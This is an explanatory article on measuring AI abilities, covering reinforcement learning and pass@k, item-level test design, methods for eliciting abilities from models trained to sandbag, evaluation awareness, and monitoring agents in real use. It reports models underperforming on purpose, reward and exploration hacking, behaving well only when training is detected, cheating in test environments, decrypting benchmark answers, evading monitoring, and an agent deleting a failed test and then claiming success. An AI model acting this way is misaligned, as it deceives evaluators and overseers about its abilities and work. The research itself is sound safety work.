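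The training method gives some reason to expect this, because it can reinforce only successes that occur. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has only about an 8% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning needs a base model that already produces good solutions often enough. It adds that models may learn to combine skills they already have, but that it is unclear how much they can learn completely new ones.

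### Lucky guesses

A base model might also overtake a trained one by guessing when k, the number of attempts at each problem, is large. Yue and colleagues used problems from the AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random from that range would have a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They found the same pattern in programming, where guesswork almost never produces a program that passes every check. They also read the solutions to the hardest maths problems that the models had solved. In one set, the base model had produced at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. For the AIME, it had done so for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain most of the base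 models' successes, though the AIME sample is very small.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that guessing matters more than this suggests. The researchers found that base models frequently reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, which inflated their pass@k. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if the written reasoning is correct too. ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought".)

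The two findings are compatible, because a base model can reach many right answers by bad reasoning and still produce one sound solution to most problems. The stricter measure can also count flawed solutions by chance, because another AI model judges the reasoning. If that model wrongly accepts one flawed solution in 20, and a problem has 50 flawed solutions with the right answer, it will probably accept at least one. The researchers had the model judge each solution several times and also reported results that counted only solutions it accepted every time. This reduces the risk unless the model makes the same mistake each time.

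### One word and a few later choices

More recent experiments have examined which changes in a model's output produce the gain. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) used a base model with 4 billion parameters that solved 10.0% of 120 AIME problems on a single attempt. Reinforcement learning raised this to 19.3%. The researchers then had the base model generate answers, but used the trained model's first choice for the next token whenever the two models' first choices differed. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the combination scored 18.4%, achieving about nine-tenths of the gain.

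Making the base model start its answer with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. The word contains no mathematics, so this third of the gain must come from something the base model could already do. The later choices are harder to interpret because the trained model makes them after processing the unfinished solution, and some may supply a mathematical idea that the base model lacked. With 256 attempts per problem, the pair solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model alone solved 61.4%, so the pair kept some of the variety that training had removed.

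Studies of the models' internals disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the probabilities of the models' outputs but did not reshape their internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were undetectable early in training and clearly present at the end. The researchers regard these as new abilities. But a feature that the early model used in only one answer in a thousand might also have escaped detection.

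Studies using pass@k disagree too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) lists some in which pass@k fell after training and others in which it rose substantially. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), training makes success more frequent on problems the base model already solves sometimes, and it may produce new behaviour on problems near the limit of what the model can do. This fits the evidence fairly well, but most of it comes from small open models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would eventually give a model abilities that its base version lacks.

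Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. If a base model finds a sound proof once in a thousand attempts and a program can recognise it, the model can solve the problem under suitable conditions. But random typing would also produce the proof, given an astronomical number of attempts. A success rate therefore indicates an ability only if it is well above the rate for guessing.

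### Looking at items instead of averages

An average also depends on which tasks are in the test. *Not a Number*, a 2022 conference paper by Burnell, Burden and colleagues, describes a hypothetical AI agent that has to find its way to a reward and succeeds in 50 of 100 trials. If the testers add 1,000 easy trials with the reward directly in front of the agent, and it passes them all, its score rises to 95%, although it is no better at finding its way.

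Burnell and colleagues propose recording the features of each task that should affect its difficulty, such as the size of the reward and its distance. The testers sort the tasks into a grid by these features, calculate the success rate in each cell, and average the cells. Adding more easy trials then makes the success rate in their cell more precise without giving that cell more weight. The testers also record features that should make no difference, such as the reward's colour, to check whether they affect the results.

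One analysis covered 68 agents from a competition in a virtual arena, using its 99 simplest tasks. Two agents had similar overall success rates, but one did well when rewards were large and close, while the other succeeded and failed unpredictably across all reward sizes and distances. The second agent also did much better with rewards on one side than on the other, which suggests that a specific problem was limiting it.

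The features also improved predictions. When Burnell and colleagues used each agent's average to predict its results on new tasks, they were wrong 33.6% of the time. Their error rate fell to 20.6% with a statistical model that also used the reward's size, its distance and whether it was in front of the agent or behind it.

In 2026 Lexin Zhou and colleagues published a more ambitious version for language models in *Nature*. Their method, ADeLe, rates a question's demands on 18 scales, including attention, several kinds of reasoning and knowledge of different subjects. A simple maths question might get 1 for formal knowledge, and one that needs advanced expertise 5. AI models assign the ratings by following detailed written criteria, according to Microsoft's *Predicting and explaining AI model performance*. The researchers used 16,000 questions from 20 existing tests.

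Next, they gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against demand on each scale. A model's ability score on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, if it answers 70% of level 3 questions and 30% of level 4 questions, its score is about 3.5. The researchers predict how a model will do on a new question by rating the question on the same scales and comparing the ratings with the model's 18 scores. They can also train a separate program to make the prediction.

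These profiles help explain contradictory results. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. The ratings also show, for instance, that a civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning requires specialised knowledge, so a model could fail it for lack of that knowledge.

The ADeLe Team measure their predictions by how often the method gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one it got wrong. Guessing would give 50%. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the figure was 88% when the method had seen other questions from the same tasks and 85% when the tasks were new. The lowest figure for any of the 15 models on new tasks was 73%. Microsoft describes the method as having "approximately 88% accuracy", which probably refers to this measure rather than the share of questions whose outcome the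 method predicted correctly.

ADeLe can point to a possible false negative. If a model fails a question whose demands are well below its ability scores, something else about the question may have caused the failure. But the method can overlook rare successes, because it sets the ability score at the difficulty level where a model succeeds 50% of the time. A model that solves one level 5 problem in ten gets a score below 5, just like a model that never solves any. The success rates at each level show this difference, so researchers need to publish them alongside the scores.

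### When reliability matters more

An average over single attempts is the better guide for someone who gets only one attempt or cannot tell a good result from a bad one. The proof checker Lean can automatically pick out the one correct proof among 20, but a patient who receives 20 different diagnoses, one of them correct, is hardly better off than with none.

Repeated attempts also cost money, so a fair comparison between two models must give both the same number of attempts and the same budget. Epoch kept Astra's official score at 3% because the other models did not get the additional attempts, which also had different budgets.

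When a single failure can do serious harm, even a high average may not be enough. A model that succeeds on each task with probability p has a pᵏ chance of completing k independent tasks without a failure. With a 95% success rate, its chance of completing 20 tasks this way is only 36%, and raising that chance to 90% would take a success rate of about 99.5%. Burnell and colleagues add that two self-driving cars with the same success rate can need different precautions. If one fails only on winding roads in fog, its owner can leave it at home on foggy days, but no such rule will help with a car that crashes at random.

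## Methods for bringing out abilities a model has been trained to hide

An AI model that usually fails at a task may be near the limit of its ability, or its training may be suppressing an ability it has. Researchers call deliberate underperformance on a test sandbagging. A developer could train a model to sandbag to hide a dangerous ability from inspectors, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its diesel cars. A model might also start to sandbag without anyone intending it, if training gave it a goal that good test results would obstruct.

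Testers try to bring out hidden abilities through elicitation, which means changing the prompt, tools, incentives or training to get a model to show the most it can do. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in ordinary testing and its score after elicitation.

### Why researchers plant hidden abilities

An elicitation gap doesn't show how much ability a model is still hiding. If a method raises a model's score from 40% to 60%, 60% may be the best the model can do, or the method may have missed most of what it can do. Researchers can tell only if they already know the model's real ability. Natural cases of hidden ability are little help because researchers know of only a few. In one, language models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

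Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, therefore planted hidden abilities themselves. They trained models to give good answers when the prompt contained a secret password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. A tester then tries to bring out the ability without the password, and the score with the password serves as the truth:

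share recovered = (score after elicitation − score without password) / (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 30% without the password, 80% with it and 70% after elicitation, the elicitation gap is 40 points. The password raises the score by 50 points, so the method has recovered 80% of the hidden ability. This share can exceed 100%, either by chance or because the method also taught the model something.

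How well a method appears to work also depends on how well the model was trained to hide the ability. Almost any method will look good on a model that hides it poorly. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2025) reports only "mediocre success" in training a model to mimic a weaker model's answers.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared several methods by testing them on planted abilities. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King report that Hofstätter's team found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out the abilities but changing the models' internal activity could not. They dispute the finding about internal activity.

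### A few correct answers

The least demanding method is to put worked examples into the prompt. It requires only a handful of correct answers and no access to the model's parameters, but its effects are inconsistent. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) tested it on several models that had been told to answer general-knowledge questions wrongly. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%.

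Guessing on four-option questions would give a score of about 25%. A model that scores 16% on several hundred of them must be recognizing some of the right answers and avoiding them, unless many of its answers were in an invalid format. A score well below chance can therefore reveal an ability that a score at chance would hide.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters by training it further on a small set of examples. It requires correct answers and either a copy of the model or a developer willing to run the training. Greenblatt's team tried it on programming, maths, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. When the answers were long, training repeatedly on a single good one often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorise.

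The examples also have to be good. When they came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they achieved with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues say this result weakens the conclusions developers can draw from safety tests like one from 2024, in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude.

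In 2026 Ryd and colleagues studied testers who are less capable than the model they are testing. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, the researchers trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time in olympiad maths, science and programming. Fine-tuning on ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99% of the model's performance. Fine-tuning on unverified answers from a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, recovered 85% to 94%, while answers from the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B recovered 40% in maths.

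### A contest between two teams

In practice, testers do not know whether a model is hiding anything. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest organised by the UK AI Security Institute and two partners. One team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities, and the other team had to work out which two.

At first the second team could only prompt the models and inspect their answers and internal activity, and they misjudged four of the five. Prompting misled them because it helped some models with no hidden abilities more than it helped Cedar, a model that underperformed on many kinds of task.

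The team then got permission to train the models. Fine-tuning Cedar on one correct solution, written by a Claude model, recovered all its hidden ability on that kind of task. Checks after the contest showed that this would also have worked on Oak, which underperformed only on cybersecurity puzzles. The team had run out of time to try it on Oak, and still misjudged three of the five models.

Training Oak on a different kind of task did not help, because Oak was not underperforming on those tasks and there was nothing to correct. Greenblatt's team had earlier found that training on one subject also brought out hidden ability in others, even when each subject had its own password. Their models, however, underperformed in every subject, so training on any of them worked against the underperformance. A tester therefore needs examples from the same kind of task on which the model might be sandbagging.

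Taylor and colleagues also tried training the models to stop refusing harmful requests. The models soon stopped refusing, but their test scores mostly fell.

### Rewards instead of answers

Reinforcement learning requires a way to judge answers but doesn't require anyone to write good ones. In one version, Greenblatt's team had a locked model attempt 640 problems, then fine-tuned it on the 64 best attempts. They repeated this 50 times. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes in code. It did much worse in maths, where the locked model was imitating a very weak model and produced hardly any correct solutions.

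A locked model that still solves 10% of problems will produce about 64 correct solutions in the first round, enough to fill the training set. If it solves only one in 10,000, the first round has a 94% chance of containing no correct solution to reinforce.

In Ryd's experiment, reinforcement learning alone almost always failed. When a weaker model judged the answers, the sandbagging model learned to write convincing wrong answers, which is known as reward hacking. When the researchers used only the ten problems with verified answers, the model never gave a correct answer, so there was nothing to reward, a problem the researchers call exploration hacking.

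Combining the two kinds of training worked much better. Fine-tuning on a weaker model's answers followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99% of performance, even when the weaker model was Llama 3.1 8B. According to the researchers, fine-tuning stopped the model from consistently answering wrongly, so it sometimes gave correct answers that reinforcement learning could then make more frequent.

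### Noise in the parameters

Another method is to add small random changes, or noise, to a model's parameters and check whether its score rises. This requires only access to the parameters and a test that somebody can mark, not worked solutions. Noise normally makes a model perform worse, but if the mechanism that hides an ability is more fragile than the ability, the right amount may disrupt that mechanism and leave the ability mostly intact.

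*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2025) reports that noise brought out Mistral Large's full performance in a setting where the model underperformed without being told to. In later studies, the effect of noise depended on how the researchers had induced the sandbagging. When Niyigaba's team told Qwen3-32B to answer wrongly, noise raised its accuracy from 27% to 56%. Le's team trained eleven models to hide an ability, and noise recovered at most 3% of it.

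Taylor's team likewise found that noise could roughly double the scores of models instructed to sandbag but had little effect on Cedar and Oak. The best amount of noise raised these two models' scores by about 9% of their original value on tasks where they were sandbagging, and by about 4% on tasks where they performed well. Noise seems to disrupt sandbagging more easily when a model has been instructed to do it than when it has been trained to do it.

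### Changing internal activity

While a language model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers. Le and colleagues recorded about 40 pairs of these lists, one from when a locked model was showing its ability and one from when it was hiding it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. If h is the model's activity at some point, they replace it with:

h′ = h − (h · v) v + t v

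The product h · v measures how far the activity h lies along the direction v. The formula replaces this component with t, the value typical of the unlocked model, and leaves the rest of h unchanged.

In one model, the value was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As the researchers raised the value from the locked level to the unlocked level, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, at about +31, and then rose steeply. Setting the value to zero removes the signal completely but doesn't raise the value far enough to restore accuracy. This may explain why *The Elicitation Game* had no success with a cruder method, which adds a push in some direction without setting the value.

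On eleven locked models that answered multiple-choice questions, this change recovered 94% to 101% of the hidden ability, about as much as fine-tuning. But the comparison favours the new method, because the researchers used the password to find out what the unlocked activity looked like, and a real tester would not have it. A version that did not use the password recovered only about 28% in a small trial.

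A tester might instead record the unlocked activity on a harmless task. Recordings made on school science questions also worked for questions about hazardous biology, provided the model hid both abilities in the same way. A direction taken from a model told to sandbag recovered almost none of the hidden ability when applied to a model trained to sandbag.

Some models in *The Elicitation Game* have an extra defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts their internal activity whenever the password is missing. When Le's team built such a model, none of the methods they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden ability. With the password, the model still performed almost as well as the original.

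They also tested one of the game's own circuit-broken models. Their change appeared to recover 89% of its ability when they scored only the most probable answer letter. But when the model wrote out its answers, the text was often incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. An awkward response format can hide an ability, but here a simple format made the recovery look much better than it was.

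### Cheap methods against elaborate ones

Niyigaba and colleagues changed a different part of the model, its attention heads, which pass information between different positions in the text. They looked for heads whose activity became less coordinated with that of related heads when a model was sandbagging, and trained adjustments to those heads alone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four models from *The Elicitation Game*. The instruct models are base models that developers have also trained to follow instructions:

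| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Writing the start of the answer | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning all parameters | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

No method was best for every model. On the two models with only a password lock, putting five examples in the prompt worked about as well as the more elaborate method of adjusting attention heads, or better. On the circuit-broken base model, the five examples worked badly, and writing the first words of the answer for the model gave the highest score. A tester who tried only one of these simple methods could easily have missed the ability.

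*The Elicitation Game* had recommended fine-tuning, but it did poorly on the password-locked models, probably because of the training examples. Niyigaba's team took these from a general-knowledge test, whereas the locked models hide knowledge about weapons and hacking. The team also seems to have used few examples, since elsewhere it compares training sets of four and sixteen. Greenblatt's team had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions.

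### Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

A model that passes a test after fine-tuning might have had the ability all along, or it might have learned it from the fine-tuning examples. If researchers trained the model to hide the ability unless the prompt contains a password, the password partly settles the question. It gives no information about the task, so a model that succeeds with it must already have the ability. Greenblatt's team add that the successful prompt must not supply the ability itself. For example, it can ask a model to translate like a professional, but it can't include a French–English dictionary.

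For an ordinary model without a password, the number of examples is the most useful clue to whether training taught an ability or revealed one the model already had. One solved programming problem cannot teach a model to program. Even 300 answers to four-option questions contain at most 600 bits of information, as much as 75 characters of plain text. The questions add some information, but far too little to teach the answers to thousands of others. If a few examples sharply raise a model's score across a broad subject, the model almost certainly had most of the ability beforehand.

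A high score after training on a few examples suggests a hidden ability only if no example contains a solution that works for the whole test. In the contest between the two teams, one task was to play noughts and crosses against a program that always replied to the same moves in the same way. After training on one successful game, most models scored close to 100%, including some that had no hidden ability, because they could repeat the moves from that game.

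An example can also teach useful habits, such as how to lay out an answer or use a software tool. This may have happened with Oak. The password raised its score on the cybersecurity puzzles by 13 points, but training on one solution raised it by about 35, so at least 22 of those points came from something other than removing the planted lock. The training may have taught Oak a better approach, or it may have brought out an ability that the password did not.

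The way Taylor's team chose their results may also have exaggerated the gains. They trained each model on the same example many times, tested it at several stages, and kept the stage with the highest score. If a model's true score on a 100-question test is 50%, the best of ten independent tests would be about 8 points too high on average. The stages of one training run are not independent, so the error would be smaller, but it could account for part of a 10-point gain.

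Here too, the proper control is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. The contest came close to this with Llama 3.1 8B, the weaker model that Cedar imitated. Training on one example raised Llama's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. If Cedar had gained only 10 points on that set, the gain would not be evidence of hiding. But a small model may learn less from one example than a large one, so Llama's gain may underestimate how much of Cedar's gain came from teaching.

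A model that nobody trained to hide anything is also an imperfect control for telling whether an example reveals an ability or teaches it. Baobab, one of the three harmless models, gained 10 points on difficult science questions. It might have learned something from the example, or it might have known more than it usually showed. Comparing a suspect model with Baobab helps to separate sandbagging from ordinary underperformance, but separating revealing from teaching requires a model known to lack the ability.

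Fine-tuning on weak answers is another way to check whether training reveals a hidden ability or teaches a new one. Greenblatt's team fine-tuned locked models on answers from the weak models that the locked models were already imitating, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The researchers treated this as a flaw in their locks, because it made the locks easier to undo than they should have been. But it is also clear evidence that the training revealed an existing ability, since answers no better than the model's own could hardly have taught it to do better.

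Ryd's results also support the conclusion that fine-tuning can bring out abilities a model already has. A model cannot learn from GPT-4o-mini's answers how to solve problems that GPT-4o-mini cannot solve, yet training a stronger model on those answers recovered most of its performance. Fine-tuning on a more capable teacher's answers would be much harder to interpret, because the model might have learned any new ability from the teacher.

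### What an unsuccessful attempt leaves open

An elicitation method can miss an ability, but it cannot reveal one the model lacks unless the model guesses correctly or the method teaches it the ability. Those cases aside, the score after elicitation is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the highest score from several methods gives the best bound. That bound can still be far too low, as it was for the circuit-broken model that Le's team built. An inspector who tried fine-tuning and every other method in their comparison, but did not have the password, would probably have concluded that the ability was absent.

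Le's team cite an argument that changing a model's parameters or internal activity gives something closer to an upper bound on its abilities, because it reaches abilities that the model doesn't show in response to prompts. This is a stricter test than prompting, but a better method might still find more. The score is also weak evidence of what the model could do with extra tools or much longer training, which Greenblatt's team explicitly exclude from their definition of a hidden ability.

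Failing to bring out an ability is good evidence that the model lacks it only if the method usually works when the ability is present. Researchers can measure how often a method works on abilities they have hidden themselves, but it may work less often on abilities hidden in other ways. Researchers can hide an ability with a simple rule that depends on a password, whereas hiding that arises naturally might depend on the situation in complicated ways. They also usually train the model to do the task well before locking it, which may make the ability unusually easy to bring back. And because the locked model imitates real attempts at the task, it still produces some correct answers that reinforcement learning can reward.

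Greenblatt's team tested whether an ability is harder to bring out if a model has hidden it from the start of training. They used very small models that performed sequences of operations on digits. Some learned to hide half the operations from the start, and others learned to hide them only later. The first group needed two to four times as many examples to reveal the hidden operations, though the number was still small.

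A model that sandbags in pursuit of a goal might also resist the training by answering correctly while it lasts, which would leave nothing to correct, and then sandbagging again afterwards. When Ryd's team gave their model cues that distinguished training from ordinary use, the share of performance recovered with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in maths and from 99% to 60% in science, according to The Decoder.

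Natural sandbagging could be easier to catch in one respect. Training had directly taught Cedar and Oak when to underperform, so they did not need to work it out in their written reasoning. A model without such training might have to work out whether it was being tested, which abilities to hide and how to make its mistakes believable. Someone reading its reasoning could notice the plan, even if no method had yet brought out the ability.

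## AI systems under test and in ordinary use

AI models often notice when they are being tested, and many mention it in their written reasoning. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. A model that notices a test might underperform on purpose, but it might also fail because it misjudges what the testers want. In a study OpenAI published in November 2026, models did worse on a safety test than in similar situations in ordinary use, possibly because they misjudged the test's purpose.

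### Warnings in a test and in real work

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied six models working as agents, meaning they carried out long tasks by themselves with software tools. During a task, the agent came across a warning, restriction or obstacle that might matter for safety and had to decide how to respond. For instance, an agent clearing disk space might find a note not to delete a certain folder.

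The researchers compared each model's success rate on the test with its rate on comparable decisions in ordinary use. According to the news site Infobae, the test was about respecting warnings, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower on the test.

Many people would expect the opposite, that a model would behave better when it recognizes a test. Depending on the model, the models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, and they mistook real work for a test in only 4.6% to 23.5% of cases.

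The models' success depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1% of all test runs, but the rate was 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings and only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in a file or web page so that an agent will follow them instead of its user. An agent that suspects such an attack has a good reason to ignore a warning it finds in a file.

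A model's score could therefore depend heavily on how often it guesses correctly. If two models always guess one of these two aims and behave identically after the same guess, the one that guesses correctly in 80% of runs will score 0.8 × 61.3 + 0.2 × 22.8 = 53.6%, and the one that guesses correctly in 40% of runs will score 38.2%.

These figures do not prove that the guesses caused the failures. A cautious model might respect warnings and also tend to assume that a test is about warnings. Or a model might choose an action and then come up with a reason for it. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agents. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct aim and naming an incorrect one shifted the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

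This experiment is good evidence that a model's understanding of a test's aim affects what it does. It is weaker evidence that a misunderstanding caused the original failures, because telling an agent that a test is about respecting warnings comes close to telling it to respect them. The researchers could check whether the agent was merely following this hint by adding cases in which it should ignore a warning, such as a fake one planted by an attacker. An agent that was merely following the hint would obey the fake warning too.

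Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test cases to real ones only approximately, and that a sample of six models limits their conclusions. A poor match could produce a gap by itself. Suppose a model respects 90% of obvious warnings and 40% of subtle ones, both in the test and in real work. If 70% of the warnings in the test are subtle, but only 20% of those in real work are, the model will respect 55% of warnings in the test and 80% in real work. The same mismatch would affect all six models, so it could explain why they all showed a gap. It would not explain why the gaps were largest in the models that most often stated an incorrect aim, but with only six models, that pattern could be due to chance.

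OpenAI reported in *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) that a test understated how often models respect warnings in production. The gap appeared in models prone to metagaming, the company's term for reasoning about how somebody will grade the work. In one example, a model wrote about getting the highest reward and wanting to "pass". Models with better scores still tended to behave better in production, so the test was useful for ranking them.

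### What the gap implies about ability

The study measures agents' propensity to respect warnings rather than their ability to do so. To respect a warning, an agent has to notice it, understand it and act on it. The agents did this in 46.1% of test runs, so they were evidently able to do it with at least some warnings. Their higher success rate in real work suggests that many of the test failures came from the agents' choices rather than an inability to understand. The strength of this inference depends on how closely the test cases match the real ones.

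A model could also score lower on a test of ability if it misjudges the test's aim. For example, a model given a difficult question about viruses may decide that the testers want to see whether it will refuse. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a related pattern in Qwen3-32B on a set of prompts called FORTRESS. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it treated the prompt as a test of its boundaries. The size of the difference depended on how the researchers had altered the model's internal activity. Complying does not guarantee a correct answer, but a model that refuses a question normally gets no marks for it.

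This kind of false negative matters most in tests for dangerous abilities. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the think tank IAPS, points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about releasing and monitoring models to risk thresholds informed by such tests. A developer that underestimates a model might leave out necessary safeguards.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. It also did slightly worse on some biology tests. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worries that it may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), though mostly out of a general concern about sandbagging. A small drop in a score has many possible causes. Fine-tuning both models on a few correct answers and then repeating the tests would be more informative than comparing their original scores.

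Evaluation awareness can also raise a score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model recognised BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and decrypted the answers.

### The size and direction of the effect

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report describes evaluation awareness as an unsolved measurement problem. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company found that its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. It says they may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. Anthropic has tried to make its tests more realistic, for instance by basing them on transcripts of real work inside the company. It also wants evidence that does not depend on realistic tests, such as results from monitoring models after release.

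Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the company's safety tests of the model, includes a figure for evaluation awareness. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, explains how the figure is calculated. An investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

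The post criticises the card for confusing wording and incomplete results, which leave it unclear how often the model is aware of a test, and for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour or in which direction. Without that estimate, the awareness figure is very hard to use. Suppose that each transcript ends in a pass or a fail, and that awareness reversed the outcome in 43 out of 100. If it turned 43 fails into passes, the model's pass rate would be 43 points lower when it did not suspect a test. If it turned 43 passes into fails, the rate would be 43 points higher. If it did both about equally often, the rate would hardly change.

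The 43% also doesn't measure awareness alone, because a model that notices a test without acting on it scores below 6. A model could become more aware while this figure fell, if its awareness affected fewer of its choices. Anthropic aims for something like this in its published principles for Claude, which allow the model to point out a suspected test but encourage it to behave as if the consequences may be real.

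Researchers can add one line to a prompt to measure how telling a model it is being tested changes its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed two Claude models in an environment where they could cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs with the ordinary prompt, but in only 7% when an added line said the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1's rate fell only slightly, from 57% to 53%. These results come from a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

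Awareness of being tested made Fable 5.2 behave better, while OpenAI's models behaved worse in the test than in production. These results are compatible if a model's behaviour depends mainly on what it infers the test is measuring. The line peralice added mentioned agent behaviour, which hints at the test's aim, while the bare statement that made no difference in Hsu and Arnesen's experiment did not mention an aim. Repeating the Fable experiment with a line that mentioned a benchmark but not behaviour would help test this explanation. The models also came from different companies and faced different tasks, and those differences alone may account for the results.

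Counting how often models mention being tested can miss much of their awareness of tests. Most of the open models in *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* almost never mentioned a test in scenarios designed to tempt an agent into misbehaving, but the paper warns that models may still act on awareness they don't express. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested models in simulated research work at an AI company. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a test without prompting in 12.7% to 17.1% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% to 36.3%. Sonnet may have recognised more of the tests or just mentioned them more often.

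Researchers can make tests harder for a new model to recognise by replaying real conversations and letting the model continue them. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that this brings the rate of evaluation awareness close to the rate in production. The paper also describes using the method to predict how often a new model would show each kind of misbehaviour. In 11 cases, the frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between the previous model and the new one, and in 8 of these the simulation was closer to the new rate than the previous model's production rate was.

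Replaying a conversation is harder when the model is an agent, because it may use its tools differently from the original agent. Another model then has to imitate the tools' replies, and OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in those replies can reveal the simulation. Tests that seemed realistic to one generation of models may also look artificial to the next. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* discusses two other remedies, limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and directly suppressing their awareness of being tested. Suppression would need a control in a test of ability, since it might also damage the ability being tested.

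### Watching agents at work

Researchers who observe AI systems in ordinary use can study tasks too long or too varied for a benchmark. They give up control over the conditions, as people who study wild animals do. They need records of both failures and successes, and they cannot rely on an agent's own account of its work.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2% of them. Agents evaded monitoring in a similar share. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. The sessions came from a public collection and from the research organisation's own use of agents, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

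Both figures measure propensity, but the deleted test also matters for judging ability, because a reader who relied on the agent's report would have credited it with work it had not done. The same thing nearly happened to peralice, who at first thought the grading software was wrong to flag several of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. A closer look showed that the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from those in its code.

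Records of ordinary use are incomplete too. OpenAI notes that its monitors can miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also prevent researchers from learning what the model would have done next. Users and tasks change over time, so two models may face different work. A rare failure or success may not appear unless someone observes a very large number of sessions.

### A port finished in 11 days

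A single large project can provide evidence a benchmark cannot. In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner reported on the use of AI to port Bun, his software for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of code, and the port took 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. A person translating 500 lines every working day would need more than four years.

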